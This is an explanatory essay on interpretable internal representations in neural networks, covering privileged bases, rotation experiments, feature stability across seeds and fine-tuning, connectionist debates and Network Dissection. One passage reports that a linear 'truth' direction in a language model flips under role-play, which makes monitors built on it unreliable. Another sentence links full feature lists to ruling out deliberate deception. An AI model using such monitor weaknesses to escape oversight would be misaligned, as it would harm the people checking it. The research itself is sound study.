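# Should deep learning move toward interpretable internal representations?

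## What it means for a unit to have a stable meaning

Deep learning, a branch of machine learning, trains neural networks, which are programs that turn an input such as a photograph or a sentence into an output such as a label or a next word by computing many intermediate numbers. Training adjusts a network until its outputs are good but places no condition on the intermediate numbers, so a network can predict very well while the people who built it cannot say what any one of those numbers stands for. Interpretability research tries to find out. For about forty years, researchers have disagreed about whether these numbers should have meanings that people can name, and whether the field should build and train networks differently to get them. Much of that disagreement depends on a small piece of geometry and on which changes a number's meaning must stay the same under.

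### Units, layers and training

A unit is one number that a network computes internally, usually the output of one neuron. Its activation is the value it takes on a given input. Units are arranged in layers, and each neuron multiplies each activation from the previous layer by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function called the nonlinearity. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) writes this as σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming activations, W is the table of weights, b is the list of biases, and σ is the nonlinearity, which acts on each number separately. A common σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

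A network's weights start out random. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, and gradient descent calculates how the loss L would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this on the next batch of examples, often millions of times. A different random start, called a different seed, leads to different final weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network, usually on narrower data.

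The activations of a layer with n units are a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units that someone reads as one quantity, and a single unit is the special case with all the weight on one axis. A concept is a property of the input or output that a person can name and recognise, such as "contains a dog". A feature is a property that the network represents, whether or not anybody has a name for it. Features and concepts do not always coincide, which makes networks harder to interpret.

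### Two units and two concepts

Suppose a layer has two units, and its input images may contain a dog, snow, both or neither. In a local code, where each unit stands for one thing, unit 1 is 1 when there is a dog and unit 2 is 1 when there is snow. Rotating the activation space by 45 degrees turns unit 1 into (dog − snow)/√2 and unit 2 into (dog + snow)/√2. This gives a distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern over both units and each unit takes part in both patterns.

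| Image contains | Local code | Rotated code | Rotated code after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| dog only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| snow only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| dog and snow | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

Unit 1 of the rotated network is hard to interpret on its own. Its activation rises for dogs, falls for snow, and is zero both for an empty image and for a dog in the snow. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and they call a unit of the local code monosemantic.

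The next layer has no such trouble. It computes weighted sums, and 0.71 × unit 1 + 0.71 × unit 2 gives back exactly 1 when there is a dog and 0 when there is none. Swap the sign of the first weight and the sum gives back snow. In general, if R is the rotation, h the activations and w the weights of a readout, then (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so any linear readout of the local code has an equally good twin for the rotated one. A loss that scores only the output cannot tell the two networks apart. (Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, is a further complication. Here there are two features and two units, and the units are polysemantic all the same.)

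The two codes are no longer equivalent once ReLU is applied to each unit. The local code is unchanged because none of its values are negative, but the rotated code loses the −0.71. The dog readout now gives 0.5 for an image with only snow in it, and no other choice of weights fixes this. Unit 1 is zero for images with neither dog nor snow, with only snow, and with both, while unit 2 is 0, 0.71 and 1.41 respectively. The readout would have to give 0, 0 and 1 for these images, which no linear function of unit 2 can do. A readout that only needs to detect a dog, rather than recover the exact value, would still work, because unit 1 + unit 2 exceeds 1 exactly when there is a dog.

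### When a network's own axes are special

A basis is a set of axes for a space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis privileged when something about the architecture, such as a nonlinearity applied to each unit, makes its axes different from all other directions. In a layer without a privileged basis, it makes little sense to ask what a single unit means, because any rotation of the axes would work as well. In the paper's experiments, adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of a very small network led many neurons to represent one feature each.

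They also warn that a privileged basis does not guarantee readable units. The dog and snow example shows one reason. If the network adds a bias of 0.71 to unit 1 before the ReLU, no value falls below zero, so the ReLU loses no information and the rotated code works perfectly again. Their small networks did this when they had biases.

In larger networks the axes do matter to performance. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took an image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated the values of a layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Retraining could not undo the rotation. When they rotated and froze the layers one after another, performance fell about as much as if those layers had never been trained.

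Training may single out particular axes even when the architecture does not. In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, layers communicate through a residual stream, a running list of numbers to which each layer adds its result. Every layer reads from and writes to the stream through a full table of weights, and these tables can be adjusted to cancel out any rotation of the stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) checked this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a 200-million-parameter transformer whose normalisation step they had modified so that rotation would not affect it. When they rotated the stream and every table that touches it, the loss changed by less than it does between two seeds. Yet in ordinary training, a typical layer of their model had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. After ruling out other causes, they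 suspect Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately, but they do not claim to have proved it. The follow-up post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* points out that plain gradient descent works the same way whichever directions in the stream carry the features.

So an axis can be special without standing for anything a person could name.

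### Stable across what?

A unit has a stable meaning when it stands for the same thing across inputs and contexts. In a stronger sense, the meaning also survives further training and reappears in separate training runs. Measurements suggest that one of these kinds of stability doesn't guarantee the others, though people often argue as if it did. The measurements also differ in whether they concern single units or directions.

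The usual way to label a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested such labels in Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google. At their strongest activations, single neurons were about as easy to tell apart by meaning as features from a learned dictionary. When the sample covered the neurons' whole range of activation, their scores dropped noticeably, while the dictionary's held up better. A label that fits a unit's strongest activations can therefore be wrong for weaker ones.

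**Contexts.** Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. When they told the model that it was opposite day, the false answers lay further along the "factual" direction than the true ones within a few exchanges. As Lampinen and colleagues note, the direction might only have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. They refitted it with opposite-day examples included and replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. Answers about basic science stayed roughly in place, but answers about the model's consciousness swapped sides. These were role-play conversations, and the effect was much weaker when the model read a text plainly framed as science fiction. Still, someone monitoring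 a model through such a direction would have to know what the conversation is about before trusting the reading.

To track features through fine-tuning, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained one on CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, and applied it again after fine-tuning CLIP. Standard fine-tuning preserved 19% of the original features. Averaging the old and new weights preserved 43%, and penalising changes in the activations preserved 67%.

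How stable a language model's representations appear depends on how they are measured. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared them with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The raw activations stayed at 0.96 or above, but the sparse autoencoder's entries fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. Chopra takes this as a real shift in what the model represents. Some of the drop may come from the autoencoder, which switches an entry on only above a threshold, so a slight movement near the threshold can flip it.

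Two studies compared units across training runs against different baselines, so their results only seem to conflict. Brown and colleagues found the best one-to-one pairing of neurons between two networks that differed only in random initialization and batch order. The match was poor, and at nearly every width it was worse than the match between two untrained networks. It improved considerably when the networks shared their first two blocks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) also compared image networks from different seeds, and found that they match better on their original axes than when one is randomly rotated.

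De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended the rotation test to 12 language models. They matched each unit of one model to its most correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. It averaged 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a tiny gap that had the same sign in all 12 pairs they compared. The best rotation they could find did much better than either. The axes therefore recur more than arbitrary ones would, but most of what a unit does in one run has no single counterpart in the next.

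The directions a sparse autoencoder learns can also change with its random seed, even when the network stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with 131,000 directions on one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the directions appeared under every seed they compared. The number of directions seems to matter a lot. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of directions with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% for a sparse autoencoder with 512 directions to 54.5% for one with 32,768. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same activations of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. Many directions recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively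 few lay in between. The unstable directions differed individually between runs but together covered much the same region of the space.

De Varda and colleagues stress that an axis may recur across models without matching any concept, and that showing a match requires an outside measure, such as human ratings of words. Still, stability and interpretability seem somewhat related. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that more stable units tend to have clearer and more consistent meanings, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable directions mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader themes.

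### Three forms of the proposal

"Networks should have interpretable internal representations" can mean at least three things, and they ask for very different amounts of change.

One view is that the neurons themselves should be readable. Some researchers want to train networks to have readable neurons, while others think ordinary networks largely have them already. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons of ordinary language models give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. This view requires the network's own axes to be the right ones, so the discussion of privileged bases above applies directly to it.

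Another possible requirement is that learned directions be readable, whether or not single neurons are. The rotated network would meet this requirement but not the one for neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compares the two options and notes that explaining single neurons is a weak approach because they may respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns. Most work on learned directions is post-hoc interpretability, which explains a network after it has been trained without regard to explanation. The drawback is that the list of directions comes from a second training process, which has its own seed and errors.

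The most modest form of interpretable representation requires only one designated layer that people can read. In a concept bottleneck, for example, the trainer matches each unit in one layer to a named concept, and the prediction must pass through that layer. Each unit has the same label in every run because the trainer assigns it, but researchers have to check whether the unit also carries the same information. Such a network is interpretable by design, meaning that its architecture or training objective requires readable parts. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) puts concept bottlenecks in this family, along with sparsity, modularity and training that discourages features from overlapping.

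People want readable units for four main reasons. The first is scientific understanding. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes features and circuits (a circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour) as the mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. The second is safety and control. Elhage and colleagues think a complete list of a model's features would be a large step towards showing that it will never deliberately deceive anyone. The third is accountability to users. Someone whose loan application is rejected by a model could learn which concepts the decision rested on. The fourth is better generalisation, which some researchers expect readable units to bring. Morelli and colleagues penalised changes to CLIP's readable features during fine-tuning and matched or beat the best existing methods on unfamiliar kinds of images.

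The main worry is lost capability. Elhage and colleagues thought every way to get features that can be listed looked possible if the model didn't have to be competitive, but very difficult if it did.

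## From the 1980s to 2012: the case for distributed representations

In the 1980s, the people who debated what a unit should stand for were mostly psychologists and philosophers interested in connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units. Early connectionists often set every connection by hand, so they tended to give each unit a role they could name. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) agreed that one unit per thing is the easiest scheme to understand, but argued that it usually wastes units and loses a form of generalisation that arises automatically when things share units.

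### The counting argument

Ten units that are each either on or off can represent ten things with a local code, which gives each thing its own unit. If each thing is a set of three active units, they can represent (10 × 9 × 8)/(3 × 2 × 1) = 120 things, and if any pattern of on and off is allowed, they can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With a hundred units, the same three schemes can represent 100, 161,700 and about 10³⁰ things.

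Hinton and colleagues made the point in terms of information. A unit that is on with probability p conveys −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. This is one bit if the unit is on half the time, 0.47 if it is on a tenth of the time, and about 0.01 if it is on for one input in a thousand, so a unit reserved for something rare conveys almost no information.

The extra patterns only work one at a time, though. Suppose units 1, 2 and 3 represent a dog and units 4, 5 and 6 represent snow. A dog in the snow turns on all six units, but so do nine other pairs of things, such as the pair represented by {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. If the code uses all 1,024 patterns, the problem is worse, because two patterns combined look exactly like the pattern for some single thing. A local code avoids this ambiguity because each of its ten things has its own unit, so any of them can appear together and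 each of the 1,024 states corresponds to a different combination.

A distributed code can represent a larger set of things, but it loses the ability to show many of them at once. This tradeoff is good when only a few are present at a time, and the later idea of superposition depends on the same condition.

### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues also claimed that a code can be more precise when its individual units are less precise. Suppose a network has to represent the position of a dot in a square. It could use half its units for horizontal positions and half for vertical ones, but two dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) would then turn on the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). This ambiguity about which x goes with which y is called the binding problem. Giving each small patch of the square its own unit solves it but takes many units. A hundred units make a 10-by-10 grid, which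 can distinguish only ten positions along a line across the square.

Coarse coding uses large, overlapping patches instead. A unit switches on or off whenever the dot crosses the edge of its patch, so precision depends on the number of edges. If 100 circles, each with a radius one fifth of the square's side, are scattered at random over the square, a line across the middle passes through about 40 of them and meets nearly 70 edges, so the network can distinguish about 70 positions along it. In general, with n patches of radius r in a k-dimensional space, accuracy is proportional to n·rᵏ⁻¹. For a feature with six dimensions, such as the edge of an object with its position and orientation in space, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

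One limit is that dots close together fall into the same patches, so Hinton and colleagues suggest patches about as wide as the usual gap between dots. Another is that nearby dots have similar effects on the next layer, which is a problem when their effects should differ.

The choice of shared units also matters. In one of their examples, a network with one unit per letter must recognise "wig" and "leg" as words and reject "weg" and "lig". The two words together contain the same letters as the two non-words, so a weighted sum that passes the threshold for both words must also pass it for at least one non-word. Adding units for the pairs "wi" and "le" solves the problem.

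A coarse unit still has a broad but stable meaning that someone could write down, such as "there is a dot somewhere in this circle".

### Generalisation and damage

Generalisation is a better reason to give up readability than saving units, which would be a weak reason on its own because hardware gets cheaper. Hinton and colleagues imagine a network learning that chimpanzees like onions. Suppose four units represent chimpanzees, three of them are also active for every other ape, and learning adds 0.25 to the connection from each active unit to "likes onions". Chimpanzees now score 1, and gorillas score 0.75 even though the network has learned nothing about them. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training weakens the connections from the three shared units. The gorillas' score falls, and the prediction that chimpanzees like onions comes to depend more on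 the unit that only chimpanzees activate. In a strictly local code, learning about chimpanzees changes nothing for gorillas unless the designer adds another process, such as letting activation spread between units for similar things.

This example counts against giving each animal its own unit, but each property could still have its own unit, so every unit could have a readable meaning. The generalisation does not depend on readable units, however. Rotating the activations, as in the dog and snow example, leaves the overlap between any two patterns unchanged, so a linear readout would generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas just as well.

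Local codes look strongest where there is nothing to generalise. The spelling of a word says very little about its meaning, so it seems natural to give each word its own unit. Hinton and colleagues showed that sharing can work even here. In their scheme, each unit in a middle layer responds to a whole set of words and supports every element of meaning that any of those words has. An element switches on only if all the active middle units support it. If a fraction p of words has that element, each middle unit serves w words, and each word activates u middle units, then the chance of it switching on by mistake is

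f = [1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

With p = 0.01, w = 40 and u = 10, f is about 0.000013, and the network needs only one middle unit for every four words.

They also trained a small network with 20 words and 20 middle units until it was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit caused 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words. With one unit per word, the same damage would have caused errors on every test of one word, or 5% of the tests. Because the network had as many middle units as words, it shows that distributed representations can tolerate damage, but not that they need fewer units. In 83 of the errors, the output was exactly the meaning of another word. Hinton and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, in which people with certain brain injuries may read PEACH as APRICOT.

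In another test they added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network. Accuracy also improved on words they left out of the retraining, because those words depended on the same connections as the retrained ones.

Hinton and colleagues concede that local units make it easier for a network's designer to know what its parts stand for. But they warn that this understanding is often illusory if interactions among many units carry out most of the computation.

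### Meaning below the level of concepts

Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) turned these ideas into a general hypothesis about the mind. He proposed that concepts have distributed representations, rejecting the view that each unit means roughly what a word means. The proposal built on his 1986 account of a network's state as a list of activations.

He reasoned that a traditional AI program can use symbols with simple meanings because it performs complicated operations on them. A neural network's units can only do simple arithmetic, so what they represent has to be more complicated. He pointed to a model of English past tenses that represents "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

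On this view, any description of intuitive thought in everyday concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. This seems discouraging for anyone who wants readable units, although a phonetician could read those in the past-tense model because its designers had borrowed them from linguistics. Smolensky set out the hypothesis without defending it, and he thought a substantial empirical test was at least a decade away.

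Learned representations were a harder case because nobody had chosen them. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on the relationships within two families that had the same structure. The inputs didn't encode which people were alike, so the network had to learn this. Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, report that some runs produced units for nationality, generation, gender or branch of the family. More often, these properties lay along principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The network had learned concepts that people could name, but single units represented them only in some runs.

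### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) is the best-known attack on connectionism. It argues that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are structured like sentences, because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. On Fodor and Pylyshyn's account, one representation in a network can cause another but doesn't contain it as a part. Spreading a representation over many units doesn't help, because those units need not be meaningful parts of the thought.

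Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" by turning on units for John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. The same six units would also represent "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". A person who could read all six units would know every concept in the sentence but not who loved whom. The designer could add a unit for each combination, such as John-loving-Mary, but would soon need about as many units as there are sentences.

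Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the choice between local and distributed codes mattered little to their argument, and they weren't defending one unit per concept. They also accepted that a network could implement a symbolic machine. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) describes the result as a dilemma for connectionists: a network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to a language of thought.

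Hinton and colleagues had already suggested using distinct patterns for combinations of an item and its role, and others later built models that seemed to meet the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether those models did. *Systematicity* compared simulations with data from human subjects and found that two widely used kinds of network generalised less than people did, while tensor networks, which can represent relations, generalised as much as people did. These results favour networks that can bind concepts together, which is a separate matter from whether each concept has its own unit.

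### The localist reply and the grandmother cell

By 2000, distributed models dominated connectionist psychology. In *Connectionist modelling in psychology*, Page (2000) argued that researchers had underestimated the local alternative. By his definition, a localist model must have some local units but can also have distributed patterns, so it can keep many of the advantages of sharing. In his reply to critics, *Sticking to the manifesto*, he added that localist models don't suffer from interference, in which new learning damages old learning. Plaut and McClelland acknowledged that interference can be catastrophic in ordinary networks that learn one thing after another.

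*Localist representations and theoretical clarity* (2000), a commentary on Page, comes closest to today's argument for readable units. It argues that distributed representations normally can't be interpreted and so contribute little to psychology, while the workings of a localist network can be transparent.

Plaut and McClelland replied that researchers should let a network learn its representations and then study them. Assigning meanings in advance leaves the researcher too many free choices, such as whether the misspelling ANTARTICA needs a new unit. They also doubted that having units match nameable things is in itself an advantage for a brain or network. In their experience, learning tends to produce dense, overlapping patterns when similar inputs need similar outputs, as in reading English words. When similar inputs need unrelated outputs, as in putting names to faces, the patterns tend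 to be sparser and look more like a local code. They admit that this is not well documented, but if they are right, how readable a network's units are depends partly on its task.

Both sides appealed to the brain. Around 1969 the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin coined the term "grandmother cell" for an imaginary neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. It was mostly a joke, and textbooks used it as a foil for distributed coding. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported recordings from epilepsy patients. One neuron responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, and others were just as selective for other celebrities.

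Such a neuron has a stable meaning across inputs, but the recordings don't show that it is the only one for that person or that it responds to nobody else. Electrodes reach very few neurons, and the patients saw a limited set of pictures. If each person were represented by exactly one cell, the researchers would have been extremely unlikely to find it. They concluded that the code was sparse, meaning that each thing activates a small share of the neurons and each neuron responds to only a few things.

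The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers disagreed in *On the Biological Plausibility of Grandmother Cells* (2009). He argued that neuroscientists had misunderstood localist models, in which a unit for one face can also respond weakly to similar faces, and that these models fit the recordings better than distributed ones. Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman replied that local and distributed codes are ends of a continuum, and that different brain areas may fall at different points along it. Their view seems safer, though neither side's evidence shows what gradient descent will produce in an artificial network.

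### What deep learning inherited

In 2012 a deep network nearly halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand classes. Researchers had trained it on more than a million labelled images without choosing what its internal units should stand for. The computer vision field quickly abandoned hand-engineered methods.

The explanation for why such networks generalise has changed little since the 1980s. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their 2018 Turing Award lecture, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say the main advantage of representing concepts as patterns of activity is "automatic generalization". If the patterns for Tuesday and Thursday are very similar, they will have very similar effects on the rest of the network, just as the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas did. Later work on disentangled representations, in which each unit represents one independent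 property, had to keep this benefit while making the representations easier to interpret.

ImageNet tested accuracy, and it gave strong evidence that learned features beat hand-designed ones. Entrants did not have to learn units that people could interpret, so the result did not show how much that requirement would reduce accuracy.

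## From 2013 to 2021: do the units of trained vision networks mean anything?

Soon after the 2012 ImageNet result, researchers started labelling the units of vision networks by the images that activated them most strongly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) did the same with random directions, using networks for recognising handwritten digits and AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 competition. Judged by eye, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit.

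If that is right, there is little point in naming units. But the evidence came from people looking at small sets of pictures, and people are good at finding themes. A sharper test is to rotate a layer, which mixes its units but keeps everything a linear readout could use, as in the dog and snow example. The number of readable units should stay about the same if random directions are as meaningful as units, and drop if the units are special. The test requires a way to count readable units that doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

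### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed such a count. The paper studied convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Each set of weights produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. In work on these networks, "unit" usually means the whole map.

The method starts from a collection of labelled images called Broden, which Bau and colleagues made by merging several existing collections. Its labels cover 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so for a picture of a dog, Broden records which pixels the dog covers.

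They then run every image through the network and record each unit's activation maps. For each unit they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its values exceed, counting all positions in all images. They enlarge the maps to the size of the images and keep the regions above the threshold. These regions, M, are where the unit responds most strongly, and the method compares them with the area L that a concept covers:

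IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The name stands for "intersection over union", and the sums run over the images. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 2,000, and 600 pixels belong to both, the unit scores 600/2,400 = 0.25 for "dog". A unit counts as a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and it is labeled with the concept that gave that score. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

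The threshold of 0.04 is low: two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. It is low partly because a unit's regions cover only 0.5% of all positions, so they can't cover much of a common concept such as sky. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

Network Dissection also checked the labels with paid online raters, who saw the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and said whether a label described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few suitable words for what those units respond to.

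### The rotation experiment

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts, then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of its last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts that individual units detected fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less.

This is strong evidence against the 2013 claim. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, also suggests why visual inspection had missed the difference. After the rotation, the top images for the best "head" direction still looked very consistent, but the direction scored lower than the original unit over the whole image collection.

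The rotation had almost no effect on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues froze AlexNet up to its last convolutional layer and retrained the layers above it from scratch, once on the original activations (51.9% accuracy) and once on rotated ones (51.7%). Retraining could not undo the rotation in Brown and colleagues' experiment because they rotated the values just before a nonlinearity, which then discarded information. Zhou and colleagues rotated them after the nonlinearity. So ordinary training put many concepts on this layer's axes, even though the network could have been nearly as accurate without that.

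The experiment compares units only with random directions. A well-chosen direction might match a concept better than any single unit, and Bau and colleagues cite earlier findings that a concept often lines up with a combination of several units. A unit can also pass the test without being monosemantic. The score is based on the top 0.5% of activations and keeps only the best label, so a unit that responds to both dogs and waterfalls could pass as a dog detector. Conversely, a unit that responds to something nameable but missing from Broden counts as unreadable.

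Bau and colleagues found that design choices greatly affected the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes. Tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 units, along with simplifying the output stage, produced many more detectors but lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. The training task also made a difference, as a network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

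### Do the same units come back?

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet from different seeds. The copies' accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one copy, they looked for the unit in another copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. The table shows their results beside the share of units that raters could interpret in the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues trained on scenes.

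| Convolutional layer | No match above 0.5 in a second run (Li and colleagues) | Interpretable to raters (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 59% |
| 2 | 37% | 49% |
| 3 | 63% | 64% |
| 4 | 92% | 67% |
| 5 | 75% | 76% |

The two columns come from networks with different training data, so the comparison is rough. Still, raters could interpret two thirds of the units in the fourth layer, the layer where units in separate runs matched worst. Bau and colleagues found that AlexNets trained from different seeds had similar numbers of detectors. The share of a layer's units that people can interpret seems fairly repeatable across runs, even where the individual units differ.

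A correlation below 0.5 doesn't prove that a concept is missing from the second network. Two dog detectors might respond to slightly different parts of a dog and so correlate weakly. Li and colleagues also point out that one network might use six units to cover the variety of human faces while another uses five, which leaves one unit without a match.

To allow for this, they predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. A reasonably good prediction needed an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that these two layers use a mixture of local codes and slightly distributed ones. From the third layer up, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers couldn't say why.

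Further training changes units as well. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept, and 135 did when a network trained on scenes was fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the first experiment, one unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector, and two other dog detectors came to respond to horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. Of the 117 units that changed, 109 took on a concept that resembled the old one in shape, texture, colour or kind of object. The changes weren't arbitrary, but the old labels would have been wrong for nearly half the layer.

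### Do selective units help?

If readable units made networks more accurate, the field would need little persuading to ask for them. Several researchers tested a related property, class selectivity, which measures how far a unit specialises in one of the classes that the network has to tell apart. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, defined it as

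selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on ships and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues deleted units one at a time, by fixing their activations at zero, and measured how much the loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to raise the loss less. Most of that effect came from the early layers. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, selective units were no more important than the others.

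They also found that networks depend more on individual units when they memorise. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the real CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood the removal of units better than the five that generalised worst.

However, deleting a single unit can fail to show that its job matters. If several units do the same job, deleting one does little harm even when the job is essential. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that selectivity looked mildly beneficial when experimenters deleted many units together. Overall accuracy can also hide the effects of deletion. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting a selective unit lowers accuracy on particular classes, while accuracy on other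 classes may rise to compensate, according to the summary by Leavitt and Morcos (2020) in *Selectivity considered harmful*.

A further problem is that deleting units from a finished network can't show whether it had to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss − α × (average selectivity of the units)

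Training favours selective units when α is positive and discourages them when α is negative. The experiment used 20 networks at each setting, each trained from a different seed.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, average selectivity was normally 0.35 and accuracy was 51.6%. Lowering selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6%. Accuracy returned to about its original level at a selectivity of 0.12 and got worse below 0.10. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 didn't reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by roughly two points. Pushing selectivity up lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and the strongest push brought accuracy on Tiny ImageNet down to about 25%.

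A network could satisfy the penalty by moving class information from single units to combinations of units. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had generally reduced selectivity rather than moved it. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed, so some of the selectivity there may have moved to combinations of units.

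Class selectivity is a much narrower property than having a meaning, so findings about it don't show that meaningful units are bad for a network. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. A unit that is 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle would be easy to interpret, but its selectivity would be only 0.29, because five of the nine classes other than its top one also activate it, making μ_rest 0.56. The ordinary average in the 20-layer network was 0.22. A unit that detects curves equally often in all ten classes would have a selectivity of 0.

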